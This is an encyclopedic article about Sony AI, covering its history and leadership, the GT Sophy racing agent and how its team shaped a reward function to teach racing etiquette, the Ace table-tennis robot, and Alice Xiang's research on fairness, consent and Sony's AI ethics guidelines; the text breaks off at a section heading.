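# Sony AI: the company, the racing agent GT Sophy and its AI ethics research

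## What Sony AI is and who runs it

Sony AI is the artificial intelligence research organisation of the Sony Group, the Japanese company that makes PlayStation consoles and camera image sensors and owns large music and film businesses. Its best-known work is GT Sophy, a program that beat top human drivers in the racing game Gran Turismo. In November 2025 it published FHIBE, a set of photographs of consenting people. Developers can use it to test image software for bias.

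GT Sophy and the ethics research each ran into a problem that other AI developers share. Racing stewards enforce rules of fair driving that nobody has written down exactly, so the GT Sophy team had to teach a machine conduct that they could not fully specify. To test whether software works equally well for everyone, researchers need pictures and personal details of many kinds of people, and gathering those can wrong the people the test should protect. Sony has also had to work out how to govern AI across a large company. Most of the public evidence on all of this comes from Sony itself.

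### From internal unit to research division

Sony (2019) announced Sony AI on 19 November 2019, with offices in Japan, Europe and the United States and a mission to "unleash human imagination and creativity with AI." It began as an internal unit and became a company, Sony AI Inc., on 1 April 2020. Hiroaki Kitano, an AI researcher and systems biologist who was the founding president of RoboCup, the international robot football competition, became its chief executive. Peter Stone, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin who has also been RoboCup's president, took charge of the American arm. Carlson's *UT professor to lead new Sony AI division*, an Austin newspaper report from the week of the announcement, put Stone's team at about 13 researchers, most of them scattered around the country at first.

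Kitano already ran another Sony laboratory, Sony Computer Science Laboratories (Sony CSL), which he had joined in 1993 and has led since 2011. Sony CSL follows its researchers' interests well outside AI. In autumn 2026 it was publicising papers on monitoring the plumes from deep-sea mining, on how planted ecosystems cool the ground in extreme heat, and on reusable formwork for buildings. Sony AI has a narrower subject and a closer tie to Sony's products, since Sony planned from the start for it to work with the business units that would use the results. The two overlap, though. Sony gave Sony AI the long-term goal of helping with global problems beyond Sony's own business, and Michael Spranger, who now runs Sony AI, also holds a research post at Sony CSL, according to the World Economic Forum's *Michael Spranger*.

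In April 2023 Sony created Sony Research, a wholly owned subsidiary covering AI, sensing and virtual spaces, and placed Sony AI inside it. Kitano, by then the group's chief technology officer, headed the new company (Sony AI, *Sony Establishes Sony Research to Undertake Unprecedented Disruptive Research*, 2023). Sony AI has since described itself as a division of Sony Research.

Spranger, a roboticist, was Sony AI's chief operating officer in 2020 and still had that title in February 2023, when Mobidictum's *Sony AI and Polyphony Digital launch a new AI racing agent* quoted him. He was president by the time Catalan News' *Sony to open AI development center in Barcelona, second in Europe* reported on plans for an office that opened in June 2024. He was most likely promoted when the creation of Sony Research gave Kitano a larger job.

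On 30 July 2024, Sony AI named Stone chief scientist and made him and Peter Wurman deputy presidents (Sony AI, 2024). Wurman had led the GT Sophy project and, before that, co-founded Kiva Systems, a warehouse robot maker that Amazon bought in 2012. Sony AI's current leadership page lists Spranger as President, Wurman as Deputy President and Stone only as Chief Scientist.

Kitano no longer runs any of this. Sony (2025) appointed him Chief Technology Fellow from 1 April 2025 and put research and development under Tsuyoshi Kodera, the group's chief digital officer. Kodera has replaced him as president of Sony Research, according to the current version of Sony Research's *Pioneering the Future of Creation*, presumably in that reshuffle or after it. Sony CSL's *Hiroaki Kitano* still lists Kitano as that laboratory's President and CEO, a post he held before Sony AI existed. He also sits on the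 Japanese government's AI Strategy Council.

Sony AI now lists research centres in Tokyo, Zurich, Barcelona, Boston and Mumbai. The list does not include Austin, where Sony planned its American laboratory in 2019.

### The flagships, and what became of gastronomy

Sony AI organises its research around long-term programmes it calls flagships. It started with three and now has six.

| Research area | November 2019 | May 2021 | July 2024 to April 2026 |
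|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming | Flagship | Flagship | Flagship, as "Gaming and Interactive Agents" |
| Imaging and sensing | Flagship | Flagship | Flagship |
| Gastronomy | Flagship | Flagship | Not on the list |
| Ethics | Exploratory research | Flagship | Flagship |
| AI for Creators | Not on the list | Not on the list | Flagship |
| Scientific discovery | Not on the list | Not on the list | Flagship |
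| Robotics | Not on the list | Not on the list | Flagship |

Gastronomy differed from Sony AI's other fields from the beginning because Sony had no food business. Sony AI (2020) planned an app to help leading chefs invent recipes, a robot to assist them from preparation to plating, and a programme of contacts with the profession, which began with interviews of 18 chefs and food experts. The app would use data about flavour, aroma, nutrients and molecular structure. In the company's example, a user who picked chocolate and junmai sake would get cauliflower, nori and sea urchin among the suggested pairings.

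Sony AI dropped gastronomy from its flagship projects between November 2022, when it was one of four, and July 2024, when the company listed six without it. The work did not stop immediately. Tarek Besold, who runs the Barcelona office, said in Catalonia Trade & Investment's *Tarek Besold, Sony AI* (2024) that his teams worked on scientific discovery and also "explore the space of gastronomy". That interview appeared nine days before the July 2024 list. The chef interviews remain on the blog, but the project's old web address now leads to a general research page with no mention of food. Sony AI seems to have demoted the project and then quietly let it lapse.

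In its 2019 announcement, Sony mentioned ethics only as an example of exploratory research. On 12 May 2021 it became Sony AI's fourth flagship project, under Alice Xiang, a lawyer and statistician who also came to oversee AI ethics across the Sony Group.

### What Sony's businesses want from the research

Sony was open about its commercial motive in the founding announcement, calling the new technology "critical to further enhancing the value" of its gaming and sensor businesses. In the three months to the end of September 2026, games brought in 1,208.5 billion yen (about $7.6 billion) and image sensors 577.6 billion, compared with 598.4 billion for music and 513.7 billion for films and television, according to Sony's *Q2 FY2026 Consolidated Financial Results* (2026). Sony AI is not a segment in those accounts, so they don't show what the research costs or earns.

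AI appeals to the games business because it could provide better opponents and make development cheaper and richer. GT Sophy is the clearest result so far. Sony AI (2023) reported that it took one year to go from a research project to a commercial product in the PlayStation game Gran Turismo 7.

The sensor business sells chips that turn light into images, and the research there covers chip design and manufacture, image processing, and ways to train software without exposing private data. Ace, a table tennis robot that Sony AI (2026) presented in *Nature* in April, also serves as a showcase for Sony's sensors. It uses nine cameras with Sony sensors to locate the ball. Three more camera systems measure the ball's spin with Sony's event-based sensors, which register changes in brightness at each point instead of recording whole frames. Ace won three of its five matches against elite players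 in the published trials, and in December 2025 it beat a professional.

Sony's music and film businesses have more mixed needs, because they both use creative tools and own the rights to creative work. Sony AI has built software that generates sound to match a video and, with the audio company Audiokinetic, a search engine for sound effects. It also works on dubbing and translation. To protect rights, its researchers are developing ways to detect when a musician's work has left traces in machine-generated music. They have also opened a discussion of a rule under which AI developers could use a work only with its creator's explicit permission. Many independent artists would welcome such a rule, but it would also suit Sony, which owns record labels and a music publisher. Sony therefore has a commercial interest in research that Sony AI presents as a service to creators.

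### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning, the method behind both GT Sophy and Ace, trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score, and adjusts itself to score higher in future. A table tennis robot might start by swinging almost at random in a simulator and, over a very large number of rallies, learn which swings send the ball back, so nobody has to program the swing. "You have to learn how to play from experience," Peter Dürr, who leads the Ace project, told the Associated Press in a story carried by the Durango Herald.

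The score comes from a reward function, the formula that rates the program's behaviour during training. For a simulated racing car, a designer might give one point for every metre of progress and subtract 50 for hitting a wall. Training optimises only for what the formula measures. If cutting across the grass gains ten metres and the formula has no penalty for leaving the road, the car will tend to learn to cut across the grass.

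Rewards also arrive over time, so the program maximises a running total instead of the next point. Designers usually write that total as r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ (gamma) is a number a little below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a 50-point penalty three steps ahead counts as about 36 points in the present decision (50 × 0.9³).

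The training produces a policy, which is the learned rule that turns what the program observes into an action. In current systems the policy is normally a neural network, a large adjustable formula. If the car is travelling at 200 kilometres an hour with a tight bend 80 metres ahead, a good racing policy would output "brake hard, hold the wheel straight".

Learning such a policy from the score alone is slow because the penalty for a mistake often comes much later. A car that enters a bend too fast may not touch the wall for another two seconds. Many systems therefore train a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward is still to come. If two cars are side by side at the same speed, one on a good line for the bend and the other heading for the wall, neither has lost a point yet, but a trained critic might estimate the first car's future reward at 300 points and the second's at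 20. Training then makes actions more likely if they lead to situations with high estimates and less likely if they lead to situations with low ones. After training, the policy drives without the critic.

### Testing whether software sees everyone equally well

Sony AI's ethics research deals mostly with human-centric computer vision, which is software that detects, measures or describes people in images. For example, a phone camera uses it to find a face and focus on it. Other tasks include locating someone's limbs, separating a person from the background, and checking whether two photographs show the same face. Sony sells cameras and sensors, so a failure in this software is a fault in its products.

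Such software can do well on average but badly for some people. A fairness benchmark is a labelled test set that lets developers compare a model's accuracy across groups. Suppose a face detector finds the face in 980 of 1,000 photographs of younger people and 900 of 1,000 photographs of older people. Its overall accuracy is 94%, but it misses older people five times as often. Developers could only detect this difference with a test set that records each person's age group.

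In Sony AI's *Launching our AI Ethics Research Flagship* (2021), Xiang explained that an auditor checking a system for bias has to know which demographic groups the people in the data belong to, but that privacy and anti-discrimination laws can make this information hard to collect and use.

Fairness is also difficult mathematically, because some common measures of it cannot all hold at once. Researchers proved this in the debate that followed a 2016 article by ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, about a tool that courts used to predict reoffending. ProPublica found the tool twice as likely to wrongly label African American defendants as high-risk. Xiang traced much of the research on algorithmic fairness to that article.

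For example, suppose there are two groups of 100 people, and 50 people in the first and 20 in the second go on to reoffend. In each group, a tool flags 80% of the people who reoffend, and 80% of the people it flags do reoffend. In the first group it flags 50 people, 10 of them wrongly. Since 50 people in that group don't reoffend, the false alarm rate is 20%. In the second group it flags 20 people, 4 of them wrongly, out of 80 who don't reoffend, so the rate is 5%. Unless the tool is perfect, the false alarm rates can be equal only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or one of the other two measures differs between them. The same arithmetic applies to any yes-or-no classifier, including one that analyzes faces, so the makers of a fairness test have to choose which errors to compare.

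## GT Sophy and the problem of teaching sportsmanship

GT Sophy learned to race in Gran Turismo Sport, a PlayStation 4 simulator from Polyphony Digital, the Sony studio that makes the series. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) splits racing into four skills: car control, tactics, etiquette and strategy. Training for pure speed took about ten days per track. Etiquette was harder to teach, because a reward function must assign a number to every situation and the stewards' rules of fair racing don't include those numbers.

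### What the agent observes and does

GT Sophy drives using data from the game rather than images of the screen. Ten times a second, it receives exact figures for the car's velocity, rotation and acceleration, and for each tyre's load and slip angle. It also receives the positions of 60 points along each edge of the track ahead and 60 along the centre line. The points spread out as the car speeds up, so they always cover roughly the next six seconds of driving. At 200 kilometres an hour, they cover about 330 metres, with a point every five or six metres.

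GT Sophy receives two lists of other cars, one for those ahead and one for those behind, with each car's position, velocity and acceleration. The team had tried imitating a laser scanner, but that left blind spots and didn't give the other cars' speeds. They also tried a grid around the agent's car, but its predictions could jump when an opponent crossed from one cell to the next.

The agent outputs two numbers between −1 and 1. One sets the steering, and the other sets the brake and throttle, from full braking to full throttle. Wurman and colleagues tested 5 to 60 decisions a second and found no substantial gain above 10.

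Sony AI trained GT Sophy with its own algorithm, quantile regression soft actor-critic (QR-SAC). Soft actor-critic is a standard method that trains a policy alongside a critic and adds a small bonus for varied actions to keep the agent exploring. Sony AI changed the critic to learn the distribution of outcomes instead of only the average. Suppose braking late for a bend earns 300 points nine times in ten and loses 200 the tenth time. A standard critic learns the average, 250, while the QR-SAC critic learns 32 values across the distribution, so it can represent the likely gain and the occasional crash separately. The policy is still trained to maximize the average, but training works better. Without this change, GT Sophy would not have beaten the best human lap at Maggiore, one of its three tracks.

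The algorithm trains the critic toward a target that adds seven steps of actual reward to Z, the critic's own estimate of all later reward. Without the exploration bonus, the target is r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ⁶r₇ + γ⁷Z. The team set γ to 0.9896, so a reward 6.6 seconds away counts half as much as an immediate one. The agent's view of the road ahead covers about the same span of time.

The game runs only in real time, so the team used 10 to 20 consoles at once, each running up to 20 cars. Within a few hours the agent could get round a track, and within a day or two it was faster than 95% of the human players in a reference set. It then trained for at least nine more days to cut the last tenths of a second from its lap times, accumulating more than 45,000 hours of driving.

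### The reward function

The reward at each step was a weighted sum of up to eight components, and the team tuned the weights by hand for each track. In the formulas below, a prime marks the value after the step.

| Component | Formula before weighting | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Course progress | l′ − l | l is the distance along the centre line, in metres |
| Off course | −(o′ − o)v′² | o is the total time off course, v the speed |
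| Wall contact | −(w′ − w)v′² | w is the total time touching a wall |
| Tyre slip | −Σ(slip ratio × slip angle) | How far the tyres slide away from where they point |
| Passing | Σ(dᵢ − dᵢ′) | dᵢ is the distance to opponent i, negative once the agent is ahead |
| Any collision | −1 | Contact with any car |
| Rear-end collision | −‖u − uᵢ‖² | u and uᵢ are the velocities of the agent and the car it hit from behind |
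| Unsporting collision | −1 | Contact that the agent probably caused |

The reward includes a passing component because an agent rewarded only for progress learned to stay behind a fast opponent and collect points without risking a crash. Under this component, closing a gap from 30 metres to 10 earns 20 points, and falling back again loses them, so the agent can't profit from repeatedly dropping back and overtaking the same car.

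The game directly measures a car's progress and detects when it hits a wall or exceeds track limits. It also detects when two cars touch, but it doesn't determine whether anyone deserves a penalty for the contact.

### Trying to code blame

Light contact is common in racing, and stewards usually accept it. When they investigate an incident, they consider its context, including the contact's immediate effect on the cars. Penalised drivers must slow to 100 kilometres an hour in marked zones of the track. The written rules are ambiguous, and two similar bumps can lead to different decisions.

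According to Sony AI's *Don't Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022), the team began by penalising every collision. The agent became timid, braking near other cars and giving way when they approached. To see the effect more clearly, the team then trained a version with very large penalties. It avoided them by pulling over to the side of the road, waiting for everyone to pass, and driving on alone, which is useless in a race.

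So Wurman and colleagues tried to penalise only the collisions that the agent caused. They considered training a classifier to assign blame but had too few labelled collisions, so they wrote rules by hand, drawing on the data they had and on conversations with stewards. Every version left loopholes. A rule that always penalised the car behind, for instance, would let an agent swerve in front of a faster car and get hit without a penalty. As the researchers tried to model blame more accurately, stewards and test drivers judged the resulting agents much too aggressive.

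The problem became urgent just over a week before the first match against top players, which was held on 2 July 2021. In a test against some of Polyphony's best drivers, the agents rammed cars out of the way and blocked overtaking attempts. The feedback was that the stewards would throw them out of the real event.

In the week that remained, Sony AI went back to a small penalty for any collision, regardless of fault, and added larger ones for the worst kinds. The small penalty closed the loopholes because every contact now counted against the agent. The larger ones punished clear misconduct without making the agent too cautious around other cars. At Sarthe, the fastest track, raising the flat penalty made the agent too cautious, so the team added the unsporting-collision component there. It applied when the agent hit a car from behind, sideswiped one on a straight, or collided in a bend without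 having been hit from behind. The team therefore still used rules to judge blame, but combined them with a penalty that applied even when the agent was not at fault under those rules.

Lee, Seno and colleagues (2025) reused much of this reward in a later agent and published the reward weights in *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo*. Progress has a weight of 1 and any contact a weight of 6. If progress is in metres there too, the penalty for contact at 200 kilometres an hour would roughly cancel the reward for progress in the same tenth of a second. That would make the flat penalty mild, but large enough that the agent doesn't benefit from leaning on another car.

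To test the collision penalties, Wurman and colleagues trained some new agents without the flat penalty and others without any collision penalties, then raced teams of four against four copies of the finished GT Sophy at Sarthe. The agents trained with fewer penalties were notably more aggressive, and test drivers and stewards judged both kinds much too unsportsmanlike. The researchers also counted "questionable collisions", but they describe the count as only a rough indication of possible penalties, so the drivers' and stewards' judgment is better evidence.

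### Practice opponents and rehearsed situations

The flat penalty no longer made the agent timid, which Sony AI attributes to better driving near other cars and better practice opponents. Racing against copies of itself had not prepared GT Sophy for people, although programs have reached the top level in Go and chess that way. A person may brake for a difficult corner a fraction of a second earlier than the agent would, and an agent that has only followed copies of itself will run into the back of them. Unlike in chess, the driver behind can then be penalized for what began as the other driver's poor choice.

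The team therefore mixed the game's slower built-in drivers with agents from earlier experiments, chosen for good behaviour. To test the mixture, they trained five agents from scratch against each of three sets of opponents. Agents trained only against the built-in drivers caused many collisions and scored moderately. Agents trained against aggressive opponents learned to keep away from other cars and weren't competitive. Those trained against the mixture did best on both collisions and competitiveness. An agent's sportsmanship thus depended on its training opponents as well as on its reward function.

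Some skills can also be practised only when an opponent happens to be in the right position. To make a slingshot pass, a car follows closely behind another on a long straight to reduce air resistance, then pulls out to overtake. The chance may come a few times in a race or not at all, and if the car ahead always keeps right, the agent learns to pass only on the left. The team worked with a retired Gran Turismo competitor to identify situations likely to decide a race, then had the agent practise many variations of them, using simple controllers to keep opponents on a chosen line. They also stored the experience from each kind of situation separately and trained the agent on a fixed proportion of each. When they had sampled at random, the agent tended to lose skills it had already learned.

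Even so, the agent gained and lost skills from one saved version to the next. The team filtered thousands of saved policies by lap time, collisions and a series of set tests. A committee then reviewed the results and videos, and Polyphony's test drivers raced the finalists. The formula alone did not guarantee sportsmanship, and much of it came from people rejecting behaviour they disliked.

### The matches

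In time trials in the summer of 2021, three leading players each tried to beat GT Sophy's lap on a different track, with a "ghost" of its car to follow. Emily Jones lost by 1.5 seconds at Seaside, Valerio Gallo by 0.2 at Maggiore and Igor Fraga by 1.8 at Sarthe. After studying the agent's racing line, Gallo later improved his time to 114.181 seconds, beating its 114.249.

The team matches put four copies of GT Sophy against four of the world's best players. Finishing positions from first to eighth earned 10, 8, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, and the last race, at Sarthe, counted double. The humans won the July match 86 to 70. They took first, second, fifth and seventh at Sarthe, earning 48 points to the agents' 30, so GT Sophy must have led 40 to 38 before that race.

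GT Sophy lost in July even though, according to Gran Turismo, it had the fastest lap in all three races. Sony AI's *The Race to Turn a World-class AI into a World Champion* (2022) traced the defeat to gaps in training. One car spun when it switched in mid-corner from a policy for driving alone to one for driving in traffic. Cars also drove too slowly when an opponent was 40 to 80 metres ahead, a gap they had rarely encountered in training. When Tomoaki Yamanaka attacked on the last lap, the agent he was chasing braked and let him by. It had little experience of being passed because its training opponents had never been good enough to fight back.

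The team merged the two policies into one larger network, had the agent practise situations missing from its earlier training, and trained better opponents. The rematch took place on 21 October 2021, 111 days after the first race, with the same players, cars and tracks.

| Race | GT Sophy's positions | GT Sophy's points | Human points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 10 + 8 + 5 + 4 = 27 | 6 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 12 |
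| Maggiore | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 10 + 8 + 5 + 4 = 27 | 6 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 12 |
| Sarthe (double) | 1, 2, 5, 6 | 20 + 16 + 8 + 6 = 50 | 12 + 10 + 4 + 2 = 28 |
| Total | | 104 | 52 |

The penalties were less one-sided. In July the agents received two collision infractions and a warning, while the humans received one infraction. At Sarthe in October the agents received two penalties for excessive contact, while the humans received one penalty and two warnings. On those figures, GT Sophy drove about as cleanly as the people it raced, or slightly less so, which was a large improvement on the agents from the week before the July match.

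### How much the win proves

Wurman and colleagues list the advantages that GT Sophy and the human drivers each had. GT Sophy had exact positions and speeds for nearby cars and could sense those behind as clearly as those in front. It reacted in 23 to 30 milliseconds, compared with the 200 to 250 usually quoted for professional athletes. The humans could see kerbs and the full shape of other cars, change gear, and steer more smoothly. The team retrained agents with reaction delays of up to 250 milliseconds, and these agents still set superhuman lap times at Maggiore. But they drove alone, so the test didn't measure how much quick reactions helped in traffic, where an opponent may brake without warning.

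Scientific American reported that the team trained a separate version of GT Sophy for each combination of car and track. The agent was still weak at strategy. It took the first chance to pass on a straight, even when that left the opponent room to pass it back. It also fought to overtake drivers who were about to serve a penalty, when a person might have waited for them to slow down.

The October result comes from three races against four human drivers, all from Japan because of pandemic travel limits. Sony AI had spent months fixing faults that the same four had exposed. The wide margin and the time trials leave little doubt about the agent's speed. The evidence on etiquette is weaker, consisting of a few stewards' decisions and the opinions of test drivers.

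### From champion to game opponent

Most players don't want an opponent they can never beat, so the commercial versions had to suit beginners as well as experts. They also had to drive far more cars. Sony AI's *From Hypothesis to Reality* describes extending one agent to more than 300 cars on any of nine kinds of dry tyre.

Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026) gives the release history. GT Sophy came to Gran Turismo 7 in February 2023 on four tracks. Version 2.0 made it a permanent feature that November, with over 340 cars and nine tracks. Version 2.1, in March 2025, let players set up their own races against it on 19 tracks. Version 3.0 followed in December 2025 as part of a paid add-on for the PlayStation 5.

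Research on the agent continued alongside the releases. *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (Vasco, Seno and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that used a camera view and measurements from the car itself instead of exact track data, and beat the best human times on an empty track. Lee and colleagues added opponents. Their policy receives a 64-by-64-pixel image and the car's own motion data, while the critic still gets exact positions during training. A memory lets the policy keep track of cars that are out of view, and without it the agent could not overtake anyone.

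Starting last against 19 built-in drivers, the agent consistently won. Mikail Hizal, a former world champion, did the same task, and the agent generally won by larger margins than he did. At Sarthe, however, it spent more time in contact with other cars than he did. The agent never raced him directly, so it has not faced the unpredictable human driving that made etiquette hard for GT Sophy.

### Letting language models write the reward

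In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), Ma, Subramanian and colleagues had a language model write reward functions as code. Its only instruction was to win races "while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". A second model compared the agents trained with these functions, using video and driving data. One of the researchers then commented on the best agent, and the language model revised its code. The process ran for four rounds.

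When a person supplied the comments, three of ten runs produced an agent that finished higher on average than GT Sophy against built-in drivers. All ten stayed within limits on collision time and time off the track, which the researchers took from GT Sophy's record. When a model supplied the comments, only three of ten stayed within those limits. The models were GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are far behind current ones, so a repeat with newer models might need less human help.

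The study also measured how vague the norm is by having ten people who knew the game compare pairs of agents against the same instruction. They agreed with one another 79% of the time, and the model agreed with them 74% of the time. Because the people disagreed on some comparisons, no reward function could match all of their judgments.

GT Sophy's own reward has changed less than one might expect. The version Ma and colleagues used as their baseline still has a flat penalty for any collision, alongside a complex penalty based on an estimate of who was at fault.

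### From the track to the table

Ace, the table tennis robot, was also trained with the critic that receives extra information. According to Sony AI, Ace's lead researcher, Peter Dürr, doubted that a policy could learn to combine raw sensor data and anticipate the ball this way until he saw the Gran Turismo results.

In April 2025, Ace won three of five matches against elite players. Walia (2026), in *Table tennis robot defeats some of world's best players*, describes these opponents as competitors with over ten years' experience who trained about 20 hours a week. According to SlashGear's *Sony's AI Robot Took On Human Table Tennis Pros*, Ace won seven of 13 games against them but lost both its matches against two professionals, winning only one of seven games. Gizmodo's *Watch Sony's AI Robot Compete With and Beat Elite Table Tennis Players* reports that Ace later won one of two matches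 against professionals in December 2025 and three in March 2026, including one against Miyuu Kihara, who was in the women's world top 25.

Ace has to handle real sensors and a real ball, which GT Sophy never did. But table tennis players stay on their own side of the net and rarely have to judge how much contact is fair, so Ace did not need a reward function for sportsmanship.

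## The AI ethics flagship and Sony Group's rules for AI

Alice Xiang, a lead research scientist at Sony AI, runs the ethics flagship. She is also a vice president at Sony and its Global Head of AI Governance, in charge of the group's rules for using AI, according to Sony AI's *Alice Xiang*. In Sony AI's *Sights on AI* (2024), she said she became interested in the field in 2014, when she built a commercial machine learning model and found no guidelines for checking its data for bias. She started the ethics research lab in 2020 and soon took on governance as well.

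The lab has recently turned towards creators' rights. In late 2024 Xiang described its work as mostly about bias and data collection in computer vision, with some early research on the harms of speech generators. By mid-2026, according to AI Magazine's *Alice Xiang* (2026), her team was focusing on responsible AI for creative industries and the protection of creators, though her listed publications are still mostly about bias and datasets. Both subjects raise the question of consent, since a model can be trained on a musician's songs or a stranger's photograph without permission. Xiang told IEEE Spectrum that problems of consent, privacy, fairness and intellectual property often start with data collection and are hard to fix at the end of development.

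### The wish to be neither "seen" nor "mis-seen"

*Being "Seen" Versus "Mis-Seen"* (Xiang, 2022) sets out the argument behind much of the flagship's research. People are "seen" when developers collect and process images of their faces or bodies to build or test a vision system, and "mis-seen" when a finished system fails on them, for instance by missing their face, taking them for someone else, or wrongly flagging them as a shoplifter. Most people want neither, but Xiang argues that developers often can't avoid one without risking the other.

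Her first premise is that finding and reducing bias requires data about the people it affects. To judge whether a set of faces is diverse, developers need a list of groups, a target size for each, and labels showing which group each person belongs to. In computer vision, a shortage of pictures of some groups is a major cause of error. People similarly find faces of other races harder to recognise, though less so if they had more contact with those races while growing up. More data doesn't help in every field. If police arrest Black people more often for drug crimes that all groups commit at similar rates, extra arrest records only repeat the distortion.

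The second premise is that collecting this data intrudes on people's privacy. A face identifies a person even when a developer has removed the name. IBM's Diversity in Faces dataset, released in 2019 to reduce bias, used photographs from the sharing site Flickr. The photographs' licences covered copyright, but the people pictured had not agreed to their use in training facial recognition. The controversy contributed to IBM's decision to end its facial recognition programme, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google faced lawsuits for using the dataset. Labelling can do harm too. The makers of another dataset, FairFace, paid online workers to guess people's demographic attributes and discarded an image if no two workers agreed. That could exclude people who don't fit the categories, such as multiracial or transgender people.

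The third premise is that leaving people out of the data hides errors without protecting anyone. Facial recognition was less reliable for Black people, yet American police used it on them. In 2019 police arrested Nijeer Parks, a Black man, after a false match. He spent ten days in jail and paid nearly $5,000 for his defence before the case collapsed. Companies often can't check for such failures in their own products because their legal teams block the collection of sensitive data.

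The law also treats the two harms unequally. Under some privacy laws, using someone's face without consent is a harm in itself, while a recognition error counts only if it leads to another legal injury. Xiang imagines an office worker whose phone, train gate, café till and office door all fail to recognise her, and whose office lights go out because the system doesn't detect her. Most of these failures would break no law, but together they would make her a second-class citizen. Xiang admits that the example is extreme and that occasional failures are more likely. She proposes considering a right not to be disproportionately mis-seen, and reviews other remedies, including trusted third parties, synthetic images and data gathered with informed consent. Sony AI's later fairness benchmark, FHIBE, uses the last of these.

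### Does better recognition mean better surveillance?

Xiang takes seriously the objection that a system that recognises minorities more accurately can also track them more accurately, and cites the Chinese government's surveillance of the Uyghurs. She argues that surveillance harms come from where a system is deployed and whose faces it searches for, rather than from whose faces it was trained on.

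A facial recognition system compares a face with a reference set of known people. Photographs in the training data help the model learn how faces differ, while a photograph in the reference set lets the system find the person in it. Xiang sees some sign of this distinction in two American lawsuits over the IBM dataset. A court dismissed the claim that Microsoft had unlawfully profited from people's biometric data, but let the same claim against Amazon proceed because Amazon might have put the images in a reference set. She thinks Amazon almost certainly didn't, because a match with an anonymous Flickr face wouldn't help the police identify anyone.

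The reply works well for individuals, because giving a photograph for training does not put someone in a police database. It is weaker for groups, because a more accurate system is easier to sell and defend, so better training data could still lead to wider use. The wrongful arrests show that police used the technology despite its poor accuracy, but they don't show that better accuracy wouldn't encourage them to use it more. The argument therefore depends on limiting use as well as improving the data. Xiang accepts that a ban would settle the conflict in law enforcement, but she deliberately leaves open which other uses to allow. She also excludes from her argument systems that keep learning from the people they watch, for which she thinks the law is right to put privacy first.

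### Measuring skin colour and diversity

If fairness tests require personal data, their measurements should at least be good enough to justify the intrusion. Two of the flagship's papers deal with measurements that other researchers had treated as simple.

Tests for skin colour bias usually sort people from light to dark. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru made this approach influential in 2018 with *Gender Shades*, which found that commercial gender classifiers did worse on women and on people with darker skin. In *Beyond Skin Tone* (2023), William Thong, Przemyslaw Joniak and Xiang added a second dimension, hue, which runs from red to yellow.

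The measure uses a standard colour system in which L* is lightness, a* runs from green to red, and b* runs from blue to yellow. The hue angle is arctan(b*/a*), and a larger angle means yellower skin. If two faces have the same lightness, but one has a* = 15 and b* = 15 and the other has a* = 10 and b* = 20, their hue angles are 45 and about 63 degrees. A light-to-dark scale would put both in the same category.

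Measuring skin colour only from light to dark can hide a bias completely. Imagine a face detector that looks fair because it misses 5% of light-skinned people and 5% of dark-skinned people. If half of each group has redder skin and half yellower, the detector could be missing 2% of the people with redder skin and 8% of those with yellower skin. When the researchers applied hue to existing datasets and models, they found biases that the light-to-dark scale had not revealed. The measure describes skin colour as it appears in the picture, so lighting and camera settings affect it.

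*Measure Dataset Diversity, Don't Just Claim It* (2024) examines how the makers of 135 image and text datasets used the term "diversity". Dora Zhao, Jerone Andrews and colleagues, including Xiang, found that the makers often neither defined the term nor checked that they had achieved it. The paper won a best paper award at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. As Sony AI (2025) explains, the paper draws on measurement theory, which social scientists use for things they can't observe directly. A dataset's makers should first define the kind of diversity they want, then choose something measurable to stand for it, and test whether the measurement captures the definition.

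For example, a team might want photographs of homes that cover a wide range of living conditions, and measure that range by counting the countries where the photographs were taken. A set from 60 countries would score well even if tourists had taken most of the pictures in hotels. To catch the mistake, the team could compare the photographs with household income data, or ask several people to rate the living conditions and see whether they agree. Without a definition and a check like this, a developer could collect many more people's data and not know whether the extra loss of privacy had made the dataset more useful.

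Other work from the lab tries to use fewer personal labels. For *A View From Somewhere*, Andrews, Joniak and Xiang gathered 638,180 human judgments of which faces look alike and trained a model to find the dimensions behind them, without anyone having to assign people a race or gender. A method called TAB reduces bias by giving more weight in training to examples that break common patterns, such as a cow that isn't on grass. These methods weaken Xiang's first premise, but it still partly holds because comparing error rates between groups requires group labels.

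### Seven principles and a committee

Sony's rules for AI are older than Sony AI. The group released its AI Ethics Guidelines in September 2018, and they apply to every officer and employee. The Japanese electronics industry association JEITA (2026) gives the official English names of the guidelines' seven principles. Early slides by Sony show what an assessor should check under each.

| Principle | What the assessor checks |
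|---|---|
| Supporting Creative Life Styles and Building a Better Society | Whether society would accept the product's purpose |
| Stakeholder Engagement | Whether Sony has explained possible losses as well as benefits, and who is accountable |
| Provision of Trusted Products and Services | Recognition errors, misuse, security holes, and physical or mental harm |
| Privacy Protection | Protection of personal data, including data that someone might extract from a model |
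| Respect for Fairness | Bias linked to sensitive attributes, and attention to different kinds of users |
| Pursuit of Transparency | Descriptions of the data and model, and the grounds for the system's decisions |
| The Evolution of AI and Ongoing Education | Development of the technology and training of staff |

Sony's principles are broad, so how they work in practice depends largely on who applies them. S&T Office Tokyo's *Sony sets out AI ethical guidelines* notes that Google's guidelines of the same year ruled out technologies such as weapons, while Sony's mentioned no specific areas. Kitano, then head of Sony CSL, said that Sony had long stayed out of arms development anyway.

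In 2019 Sony set up an AI Ethics Committee to review uses of AI in advance, make recommendations and offer support. The chief executive names its chair, who appoints the other members. A steering committee delegates work to working-level members, who report back to it and run working groups with people from the business units and head-office departments. The AI Ethics Office, created in 2021, serves as the secretariat and took over the role from an AI Collaboration Office.

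Nikkei's *Is that artificial intelligence ethical?* (2020) reported that the committee would have the power to halt a product's development, and that Sony would modify or drop products it found ethically deficient.

### A product from planning to release

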